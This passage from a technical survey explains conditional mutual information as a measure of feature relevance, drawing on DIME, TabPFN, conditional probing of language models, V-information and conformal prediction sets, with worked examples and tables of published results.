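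DIME can also use free information z, such as a patient's age, by giving it to both networks. The value network then estimates I(Y;X_i|x_S,z).

### DIME's accuracy in tests

Gadgil and colleagues tested the method on six datasets.

| Dataset | What the network predicts | What it can acquire | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | a handwritten digit | 784 pixels | 60,000 |
| Intubation | whether an emergency patient needs breathing support | 35 groups of features | 65,515 |
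| ROSMAP | whether dementia will begin within three years | 43 groups of features | 13,438 |
| Imagenette | which of 10 kinds of object a photograph shows | 196 patches | 13,395 |
| ImageNet-100 | which of 100 kinds of object a photograph shows | 196 patches | 135,000 |
| MHIST | whether a bowel polyp is benign or precancerous | 196 patches | 3,152 |

The experiments compared DIME with methods that choose one fixed set of features, including mRMR and a neural network called a concrete autoencoder. The adaptive methods in the comparison were EDDI, a version of EDDI for images, two reinforcement learning methods, and the policy network of Covert and colleagues.

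DIME with the penalty rule did best on both medical datasets and all three image datasets. It reached more than 90% accuracy on MNIST with an average of about 10 of the 784 pixels, and nearly 97% on Imagenette with about 15 of the 196 patches. The policy network was the strongest adaptive competitor. The penalty let DIME use more features on hard cases, and this version consistently beat DIME with a fixed budget, so part of its lead over other methods comes from the stopping rule rather than its estimates of CMI.

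DIME beat EDDI and a reinforcement learning method by a wide margin when features had different costs, which were measured in seconds for ROSMAP and estimated by a physician for intubation. On MHIST, a sketch of the edges in the image was available at no cost. Performance improved more when both networks received the sketch than when only the predictor did.

A policy only needs to rank the candidate features correctly, so good predictions from few features don't prove that the CMI estimates are accurate. True CMI values are unknown for real data, so Gadgil and colleagues compared the value network's estimates with how much loss and entropy fell after each acquisition. On MNIST and Imagenette, the estimates agreed closely with these falls, and the relationship was roughly linear.

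This is a good test of the value network but a weak one of the predictor, because the falls come from the same predictor that supplied the training targets. If the predictor had failed to learn an interaction, the estimated and measured values would both be too low but still agree. The test also covers only the features the policy acquired. A simulation with known CMI values, like those in the pump table, would test both networks.

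### Pretrained tabular models

Since 2025, researchers have used pretrained tabular models as any-subset predictors, which removes even the single training run. TabPFN, the best known of these models, was trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes a new dataset as part of its input and predicts the outputs of new cases in one pass, without changing its weights. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that TabPFN's outputs are useful as probabilities because the training objective pushes them towards the predictions an ideal Bayesian reasoner would make from the same data, if the reasoner's prior beliefs matched the distribution of synthetic datasets.

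Olsen and Christensen tested three ways of making TabPFN predict from a chosen set S:

- Separate: give it the dataset with only the columns in S.
- Direct: give it the whole dataset, but mark the other features as missing in the new cases.
- Augmented: give it a dataset that already contains cases with each set of features missing.

The separate method needs a new pass over the training data for every S, and the computation for each pass grows with the square of the number of training cases. The direct method uses the same training data every time, so recent versions of TabPFN can store the result of one pass and reuse it. But the direct method gives p(y|x_S) only if the model correctly averages over missing values. The augmented method gives the model examples of each feature set, but the sets must share a limited number of training cases. With eight features and a limit of 50,000 cases,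 each set gets only about 197.

Olsen and Christensen wanted Shapley values for another model's predictions, so they used TabPFN to estimate that model's expected output. The same three methods can estimate CMI if they predict the real output instead of the model's and the analyst compares log losses. In their simulation with eight Gaussian features and 1,000 training cases, TabPFN beat the generative methods when neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9. Methods that assumed Gaussian features did better still, because the assumption was true. Across all their simulated and real data, TabPFN was usually the most accurate method. Tree-based models were slightly better when the model being explained was not smooth, but they took much longer.

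*Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (2026) combines TabPFN with a test that compares a feature's real values with values sampled conditional on all the other features. The test gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the feature's leave-one-out score is zero. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a newer version of TabPFN, lists relevance testing and conditional Shapley values among the model's uses. TabPFN can also generate data by predicting one feature at a time, as EDDI's sampler would need to, but *From Data to Program* (2026) found that the resulting densities do not integrate to one. A CMI computed from them could therefore be wrong even if the individual predictions looked reasonable. ASPIRE, from *Towards Universal Neural Inference* (2025), predicts any target from the known features of a case, a few complete examples,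 and written descriptions of the dataset and target.

### Missing records and rare tests

DIME needs complete training cases, because it must be able to reveal any feature. Hospital records are rarely complete, and doctors don't choose tests at random. Kobayashi, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-To-Measure*, give conditions under which an analyst can still estimate the CMI of a test from the patients who had it:

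- The decision to order the test depends only on the recorded features.
- Ordering the test does not itself affect the outcome.
- Every kind of patient has some chance of getting the test.

The first condition fails if doctors order a scan because a patient looks unwell and nobody records that impression.

A method called L2M trains a predictor on random subsets of features from many different tasks, with many patterns of missing data. It then trains a policy to choose the feature with the highest CMI. For a new task, L2M takes the available cases as input and needs no further training. It had lower log loss than DIME and other methods trained separately on each task, especially when there were few labelled cases and many missing values. In the main tests on real data, pretraining used real feature values with artificial outputs. When the pretraining features were artificial too, L2M still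 beat random acquisition on real data, but it no longer clearly beat the task-specific methods.

Rare tests cause another problem, because a prediction can be uncertain when the model has too few similar cases to learn from. Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi (2026), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models*, separate this uncertainty from the kind that remains because the known features don't determine the output. The CMI should include only the uncertainty that the known features leave in the output, not the uncertainty due to too few cases.

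Suppose a disease has a probability of 0.5 and a rare test comes back positive. The model was trained on so few results from this test that it gives equal weight to probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 for such patients. Its prediction is the average, 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the result appears uninformative. But whichever probability is right, the true remaining entropy is only 0.469 bits.

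Kobayashi and colleagues correct for this by drawing several plausible versions of the predictive distribution, computing the entropy of each, and averaging the entropies. In simulations, the correction reduced the bias and made the rankings of acquisition policies more accurate, with the largest gains when many values were missing. On data from intensive-care patients at risk of sepsis, it also reduced the bias but did not improve the rankings, probably because the corrections were too imprecise to change the order of the policies.

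### Searching conditioning sets for causes

Causal discovery also needs predictions from a huge number of feature sets. *Scalable Causal Structure Learning via Amortized Conditional Independence Testing* (Leiner, Manzo et al., 2025; first released in 2023) examines which gene mutations in a tumour lead to which later metastases (secondary tumours). Mutations come first, so the direction of any effect is known. Under standard assumptions, a mutation directly causes a metastasis only if the two remain dependent given all the other mutations together with each possible subset of the other metastases. With 20 other metastases, each pair requires about a million tests.

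Leiner and colleagues train one network for each variable, hiding random subsets of the metastases so that the network can predict its variable from any conditioning set. To test for dependence, they multiply the prediction errors for the mutation and the metastasis and check whether the average product differs from zero. The program searches for the conditioning set with the weakest evidence of dependence, using a smooth approximation that allows gradient descent over sets. If the dependence is significant even with that set, the program reports a causal link.

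The analyst sets the probability of keeping each metastasis in a training mask. Leiner and colleagues suggest a high probability when few variables are linked, since large conditioning sets are then more appropriate, and a lower one otherwise. In simulations based on real cancer data, the method handled hundreds of variables, kept false positives at the intended rate and had good power. It can still report a false link if its search misses the conditioning set that makes a pair independent.

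The test measures covariance, which is easier to handle than CMI but misses some dependence. If Y = A XOR B, the covariance between A and Y is +0.25 when B is 0 and −0.25 when B is 1. These average to zero, so the test does not detect the dependence, although the CMI between A and Y given B is 1 bit.

### Masked sequences and diffusion models

Some networks learn to predict from any subset of features as part of their normal training. A masked sequence model is trained to fill in randomly hidden positions in a sequence, so it already estimates the distribution of each hidden position given the visible ones. In *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models*, Wang, Sharma and Li (2026) use such models to estimate the CMI between two hidden positions.

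They put each possible symbol in the first position in turn, run the model, and measure how much the entropy of the second position falls on average. Doing this for all pairs in a Sudoku grid takes 730 runs, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 81 cells, plus one with nothing added. To avoid these repeated runs, they train a small network to predict all the CMI values from the model's internal activations in a single pass.

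The model can use the estimates to choose positions with low CMI, which it can safely fill at the same time. On 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles, filling one cell at a time solved 61.6% with an average of 53.9 runs of the model. The CMI method solved 63.6% with 15.2 runs, though the gain in puzzles solved could be chance. Filling four cells at a time without regard to dependence took 14.9 runs but solved 52.4%. For protein sequences, the CMI method cut the number of runs from 74.8 to 15.3, but the generated proteins resembled real ones less closely.

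The small network learns from the large model's probabilities, so its estimates describe what the large model has learned about the sequences. The large model's predictions may be inconsistent with one another. True CMI is symmetric, but the fall in entropy at position 2 after filling position 1 can differ from the fall at position 1 after filling position 2.

*DIPHINE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2026) applies masking to continuous variables. It studies systems with two parts that change over time, such as heartbeat and breathing, and divides the information shared between the system's present and next states into sixteen redundant, unique and synergistic components. This requires nine mutual informations, one for each pairing of a set of present variables with a set of future ones.

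One diffusion network, trained to remove noise from data, supplies all nine. For each pairing, a mask sets which variables the network recovers from noise, which it receives as known, and which it ignores. The more the known variables change the network's estimate of how to remove the noise, the more information they carry about the variables being recovered. Summing the squared changes over all noise levels, with suitable weights, gives the mutual information.

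On simulated Gaussian systems with 100,000 time points, the average error was about 0.01 nats when each part had one dimension and 0.06 to 0.08 nats when each had ten. MINE, nearest neighbours and two other estimators had larger errors, even with a separate estimator for each of the nine terms. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues prove that errors accumulate most in the part that is synergistic in both the present and the future, which combines four or six of the nine estimates.

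Subtracting one of these mutual informations from another can also give a CMI. Transfer entropy, for example, is the information that one part's present state adds about the other part's next state when the other part's present state is already known. In recordings from healthy volunteers, transfer entropy between breathing and heartbeat was higher in both directions in young people than in elderly people, consistent with earlier findings that ageing weakens the coupling between the two.

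## Whether the score describes the data, a trained model or a decision

A network trained to predict the real output from any set of features estimates what those features reveal about the world. If it learns to reproduce another program's predictions instead, its scores describe that program. Covert and colleagues separate these two uses by defining the value of a set of features in two ways. Universal predictive power compares the best possible predictors:

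v(S) = lowest expected loss with no features − lowest expected loss with the features in S

Under log loss this is I(Y;S). Model-based predictive power is v_f(S), the drop in loss that SAGE measures for one trained model f.

A trained model's scores can differ a lot from the scores for the data if the model has learned only part of the pattern. Suppose a program gives the pump a 75% chance of running when the switch is on and 0% when it is off, and ignores both power lines. Its subset-averaged scores, which an engineer needs to check the program, are 0.549 bits for the switch and 0 for each line. Someone studying the pump itself needs the scores for an ideal predictor, which are 0.651 bits for the switch and 0.151 for each line.

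Catav and colleagues call these the model and natural scenarios, which differ most in how they treat correlated features. If several genes rise and fall together, a scientist regards them as equally informative about a disease, whereas an engineer wants to know which of them the program uses. Catav and colleagues proposed the subset-maximum score for the scientist's purpose. König (2023) argues in *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* that "interpretability" has no single definition because the word covers several incompatible goals, and that each goal needs its own target quantity.

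### A model that ignores an exact copy

Suppose the pump data also include the duplicate switch reading D, and a program computes A AND (B OR C) without reading D. As in SAGE, the analyst finds v_f(S) by averaging the program's predictions over many values of the hidden features. The scores depend on how the analyst draws those values.

Conditional filling-in draws the hidden values from their distribution given the known ones. If D is on, A must be on too, so giving the program only D has the same effect as giving it only A. Independent filling-in draws the hidden values without regard to the known ones, so D has no effect. The table gives the subset-averaged scores in bits for this program and for a second one that reads D and ignores A.

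| Program | Filling-in | A | D | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reads A | conditional | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| reads A | independent | 0.651 | 0 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| reads D | conditional | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| reads D | independent | 0 | 0.651 | 0.151 | 0.151 |

The conditional scores equal the averages of the CMI, so both readings receive credit no matter which one the program uses. Covert and colleagues note that the symmetry condition implies this for any two features that determine each other. They accept that a feature the model doesn't use can score above zero, and say this may sometimes be desirable. Filling in missing features independently makes the scores better reflect how the model works, but worse reflect the information in the features.

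### The case for independent filling-in

The two programs in the table give the same answer for every input that can occur, but if the wire to sensor A broke, the first program would go wrong and the second would not. Only the independent scores show this difference. They also assign zero to any feature if changing it never changes the model's output, which the conditional scores do not always do.

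*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) applies this argument to loans. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by one of the two scores, and replaced as many as ten of the top features with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the independent ranking, because the conditional ranking included features that the model barely used.

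The test was almost bound to give this result, because setting feature i to its mean μ_i in a logistic regression lowers the log odds by β_i(x_i − μ_i), where β_i is the feature's coefficient. This is exactly the feature's independent score for the log odds. The result also doesn't show what applicants should do, since someone who changes jobs to raise their income may also change several other features. König treats such advice as a question about causes, which neither way of filling in feature values can answer alone.

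### The case for conditional filling-in

Filling in features independently gives the model inputs that could never occur, such as a pump whose two switch readings disagree. Training does not determine how the model responds to them. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that labels any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If the analyst hides pixels by blacking them out, the scores for a real photograph of a dog depend heavily on this quirk. The paper also describes a more serious consequence, which Slack and colleagues first demonstrated. Someone can manipulate a model's explanations by changing how it behaves on impossible inputs, without changing how it behaves on real cases.

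Conditional scores can also reveal that a model's inputs act as proxies for a feature it omits. Chen and colleagues used data on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). BMI scored zero with independent filling-in but above zero with conditional filling-in, because it is correlated with features the model uses. If the omitted feature were race, an auditor would want to know that the model's predictions were still correlated with it.

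The conditional scores also did better at finding causes in a simulation. Chen and colleagues took real gene activity from leukaemia patients and generated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by their conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by their independent scores, because a gene the Lasso had dropped could still get credit. Replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated genes, also improved the independent ranking, so part of the problem came from the choice of model.

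However, conditional distributions are hard to learn. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) avoids impossible inputs by training a model either to fill in plausible values or to predict v_f(S) directly. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that conditional scores depend too much on the input distribution and can mislead people about the model. Their compromise, ManifoldShap, fills in features independently but evaluates the model only on inputs that resemble real data. For the pump, this would exclude every case in which A and D disagree, and only those cases distinguish the two programs.

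*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between independent and conditional filling-in as controversial, and compares the two in a fairness audit on US census data. Much of the disagreement disappears once the analyst states the question. Independent filling-in suits an analyst who wants to know how a model responds when one input changes by itself, provided that the model's behaviour on unusual inputs matters. If the question is what an observer learns from a feature, conditional filling-in is the suitable version, and only this version gives the CMI when the model is ideal.

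### Information that a limited predictor can use

Universal predictive power assumes an ideal predictor, and model-based predictive power assumes one particular model. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, work between the two. The analyst chooses a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear models or all networks of a certain size. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can reach given X, and the usable information, or V-information, is

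I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, the score is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear models that predict a bell curve of fixed width, the score is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

Encryption shows why the restriction can be useful. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decipher it. But it has almost no usable information for a realistic reader. Deciphering the message increases its usable information, whereas processing X can never increase the ordinary mutual information I(Y;X). Unlike mutual information, V-information is also not symmetric, since some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

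The conditional version replaces both entropies in the CMI with their restricted counterparts:

I_V(X_i→Y|S) = H_V(Y|S) − H_V(Y|S,X_i)

A feature can be worth more to a restricted family of models V than its true CMI. Suppose V contains only logistic regressions without interaction terms. The best of these has an expected log loss of 0.853 bits given both power lines, compared with 0.75 for an ideal predictor, because it cannot represent that one live line is as good as two. Adding the switch lets the regression bring its loss as close to zero as we like, since the pump runs exactly when 2A + B + C is at least 3. The switch is therefore worth 0.853 bits to this family, which is 0.103 bits more than the true CMI. Those extra bits were already available from the power lines, but the regression could not use them until it had the switch.

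A feature that contains nothing new can still provide the maximum usable information. Let Y = A XOR B, and let a third feature P also equal A XOR B. A and B determine P, so its CMI given them is zero. A logistic regression gets nothing from A and B alone but predicts Y perfectly once it also has P, so P provides 1 bit of usable information. An exact copy of a known feature still adds nothing to a logistic regression. But usable information can be zero for a relevant feature and positive for one that reveals nothing new.

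The gains along any ordering of the features still add up to the total, so an analyst can compute subset-averaged scores. The gains are also still never negative, as long as every predictor in V has a counterpart that ignores the added feature. Estimation becomes easier. Xu and colleagues prove that for families of limited complexity, the error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N with N cases, even for data with many dimensions.

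### Conditional probing

Researchers who want to know what a neural network's internal activations represent can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from those activations, such as whether a word is a noun. The word itself is usually enough to predict this, so they compare the probe's performance with that of a baseline probe given only the word.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's score can mislead. Suppose a layer encodes the part of speech only for ambiguous words. A probe on that layer would do worse than the baseline, although the layer contains exactly what the baseline lacks. They instead condition on the baseline. One probe receives the baseline and the layer's activations, and the other receives the baseline and zeros. The difference in their log loss estimates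 I_V(activations→Y|baseline).

They applied this to ELMo, a language model with one layer that represents each word alone and two that use its context. For parts of speech, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditioning on the word gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent decline between the layers came from a loss of information about the word itself. In RoBERTa, which has twelve contextual layers, part-of-speech information beyond what the word provides also persisted into much deeper layers than subtraction suggested. For names and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern across layers.

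Ordinary CMI cannot measure how accessible a property is in a model's activations. The activations are computed from the text, so they can never contain more information about the property than the text does. A layer that gave every sentence a unique random number would score as well as the best language model. Restricting the probe makes the result depend on how accessible the information is, so a different family of probes can give a different result.

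### Probes of language models in 2025 and 2026

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) adds a second reference point. It defines the floor as what a declared set of simple inputs can predict, the ceiling as what the full input can predict, and the headroom as the gap between them. Garg rechecked four well-known studies of language models and related networks by computing floors from the input text or game moves alone. The table shows some of the results, as R² for locations and accuracy for everything else.

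| What the probe predicts | Floor | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Locations within New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Black, white or empty squares in Othello, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| The same board as "mine", "theirs" or empty, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translated statements, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A user's age, gender, education or economic status | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

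The floor for Othello was based on which player placed each disc and ignored the flips that change a disc's colour. The "mine or theirs" probe therefore detected information about the flips, and the truth probe detected information that did not depend on wording. The New York and user results provide little evidence either way, because borough names and the users' own words predict the answers about as well as the probes do.

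A probe that scores below the floor may still have found new information, which was the original reason for conditional probing. The black-and-white Othello probe could capture information about some flips but miss some of the placements. Only a probe given both the placements and the activations could rule this out.

Garg also shows that conditional probing can wrongly suggest that a network has got worse when the data change. A small transformer learned to combine the results of several studies, which requires inferring how much the studies' true effects vary. When the studies became noisier, the conditional gain for one target fell from 0.58 to 0.31 in units of R², but the available gain, or headroom, also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The network therefore still recovered about 95% of the headroom. If the target changes by at most M as a hidden quantity Z varies, CMI limits the headroom to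 M² · I(X;Z|O)/(2 Var(T)), where T is the target, O the simple inputs, X the additional evidence, and the CMI is in nats.

Finding usable information in a network does not prove that the network uses it. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studies prosody, the stress and intonation of speech, in models that take audio as input. It uses V-information with linear predictors to distinguish prosody that is hard to extract from prosody that the model ignores even though it is easy to extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses conditional V-information to compare representations, measuring what one representation adds about the output beyond what another provides.

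Other work treats the language model itself as the observer. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), for example, notes that the usable information in a single case can be negative, when the model would have predicted better without the input. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) measures the usable information in written explanations as 0.178 for school mathematics problems, near zero for several other tasks, and −0.222 for the sentiment of film reviews. The true average cannot be below zero if the model family can ignore the explanation, so a negative estimate must come from imperfect training or limited data. The estimate therefore describes particular trained models rather than the best member of their family.

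### Losses other than log loss

V-information restricts the predictor and keeps log loss. Generalised information, which goes back to DeGroot in 1962, does the reverse. Its predictor is ideal, but the loss can be anything that matters to the person making the decision. H_ℓ(Y|S) is the lowest expected loss ℓ that an observer who knows S can achieve by choosing the best action, and the value of a feature is

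I_ℓ(Y;X_i|S) = H_ℓ(Y|S) − H_ℓ(Y|S,X_i)

Log loss gives the CMI, and squared error gives the reduction in variance from earlier sections. This value is never negative, and processing a feature cannot increase it, but a value of zero no longer means the feature leaves the predictive distribution unchanged.

Suppose an observer only has to guess whether the pump is running and wants to be right as often as possible.

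| Already known | Value of B in bits | Reduction in wrong guesses from B |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.049 | 0 |
| A | 0.156 | 0 |
| C | 0.156 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.250 | 12.5 percentage points |

Greedy selection by error rate would choose the switch, which lowers the error from 37.5% to 12.5%. It would then stop because neither power line alone lowers the error further, although both together remove the remaining errors. Scoring features in bits avoids this because log loss falls whenever the probabilities improve, even if the best guess does not yet change.

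A feature whose CMI is zero leaves the observer's probabilities unchanged, so it cannot help with any decision about that output, while a feature whose CMI is positive helps with at least one. An analyst who does not know how people will use the predictions therefore has good reason to measure relevance in bits. But when the analyst knows the decision and its consequences, the CMI can rank features in the wrong order, as in the earlier example of two tests for three diseases.

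### Prediction sets

A doctor might want a short list of diagnoses that almost certainly includes the right one. Conformal prediction produces such lists. In the simplest version, the analyst runs a trained classifier on held-out cases and finds a threshold that the classifier's probability for the true label exceeds in, say, 90% of them. The prediction set for a new case contains every label whose probability is above the threshold. If new cases resemble the held-out ones, the set contains the true label about 90% of the time, even when the classifier's probabilities are wrong. A better classifier gives smaller sets, so an analyst can score a feature by how much using it shrinks the sets.

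Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, connect this reduction to CMI. They define a family of losses in which each label in the set costs 1 and missing the true label costs 1/λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. The best set includes a label when its probability p is at least λ, so each label costs min(1, p/λ) on average. Averaging this cost over all values of λ gives

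∫₀¹ min(1, p/λ) dλ = p + p ln(1/p)

Summing this over the labels gives 1 plus the entropy in nats. The 1 cancels when we subtract one entropy from another, so the Shannon CMI is exactly the average of the generalised information I_λ over all values of λ.

For power line B when nothing else is known, I_λ is 0.083 at λ = 0.3 and zero at λ = 0.5, below 0.25 and above 0.75. Its average over λ is the CMI, 0.034 nats or 0.049 bits. Two features can therefore have the same CMI but be useful at different values of λ. Zhang and Bates construct such a pair, in which one feature shrinks the prediction sets more when they have to contain the true label at least 60% of the time, and the other shrinks them more when the required rate is lower.

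The reduction in set size provably lies between two members of the family, at the thresholds before and after adding the feature, apart from errors in the model and the calibration. The bounds were tested in 11 settings, comprising three synthetic ones, four tabular datasets (wine quality, human activity, handwritten or printed letters, and forest cover) and four image datasets. Violations generally shrank towards zero as the samples grew. The evidence is strongest for the synthetic data, where the true probabilities are known, because the bounds for real data had to be estimated from the models.

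Zhang and Bates then used greedy selection in ten of these settings. For each real dataset, a single masked classifier made predictions from any set of features. For five of the settings, the table gives the average size of the 90% prediction sets (smaller is better) over the whole selection sequence.

| Setting | Labels | Chosen by set size | Chosen by CMI | Chosen by accuracy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
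| Synthetic, many rare labels | 40 | 2.24 | 2.45 | 3.61 | 3.05 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 100 | 12.68 | 13.76 | 12.87 | 14.24 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| Letters | 26 | 2.75 | 2.80 | 2.88 | 4.46 |
| Forest cover | 7 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.59 |

Selecting features by set size usually gave the smallest sets. Zhang and Bates acknowledge that this is partly expected, because the method optimises the quantity in the table. In the synthetic setting, the most probable label was right less often when selecting by set size (75.0% of the time) than when selecting by CMI (76.7%). The criteria order the features differently, but the practical difference is negligible for forest cover.

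The reason for the difference varies between datasets. Zhang and Bates also selected features by I_λ near the calibrated threshold, computed from the classifier's probabilities in the same way as the CMI. In the synthetic setting this gave sets of 2.24 labels, as small as those from the set-size criterion, so the choice of loss explains the difference. On CIFAR-100 it gave sets of 13.70 labels, hardly better than the CMI, so most of the difference there seems to come from errors in the classifier's probabilities, which the set-size criterion partly corrects by calibrating on labelled cases.
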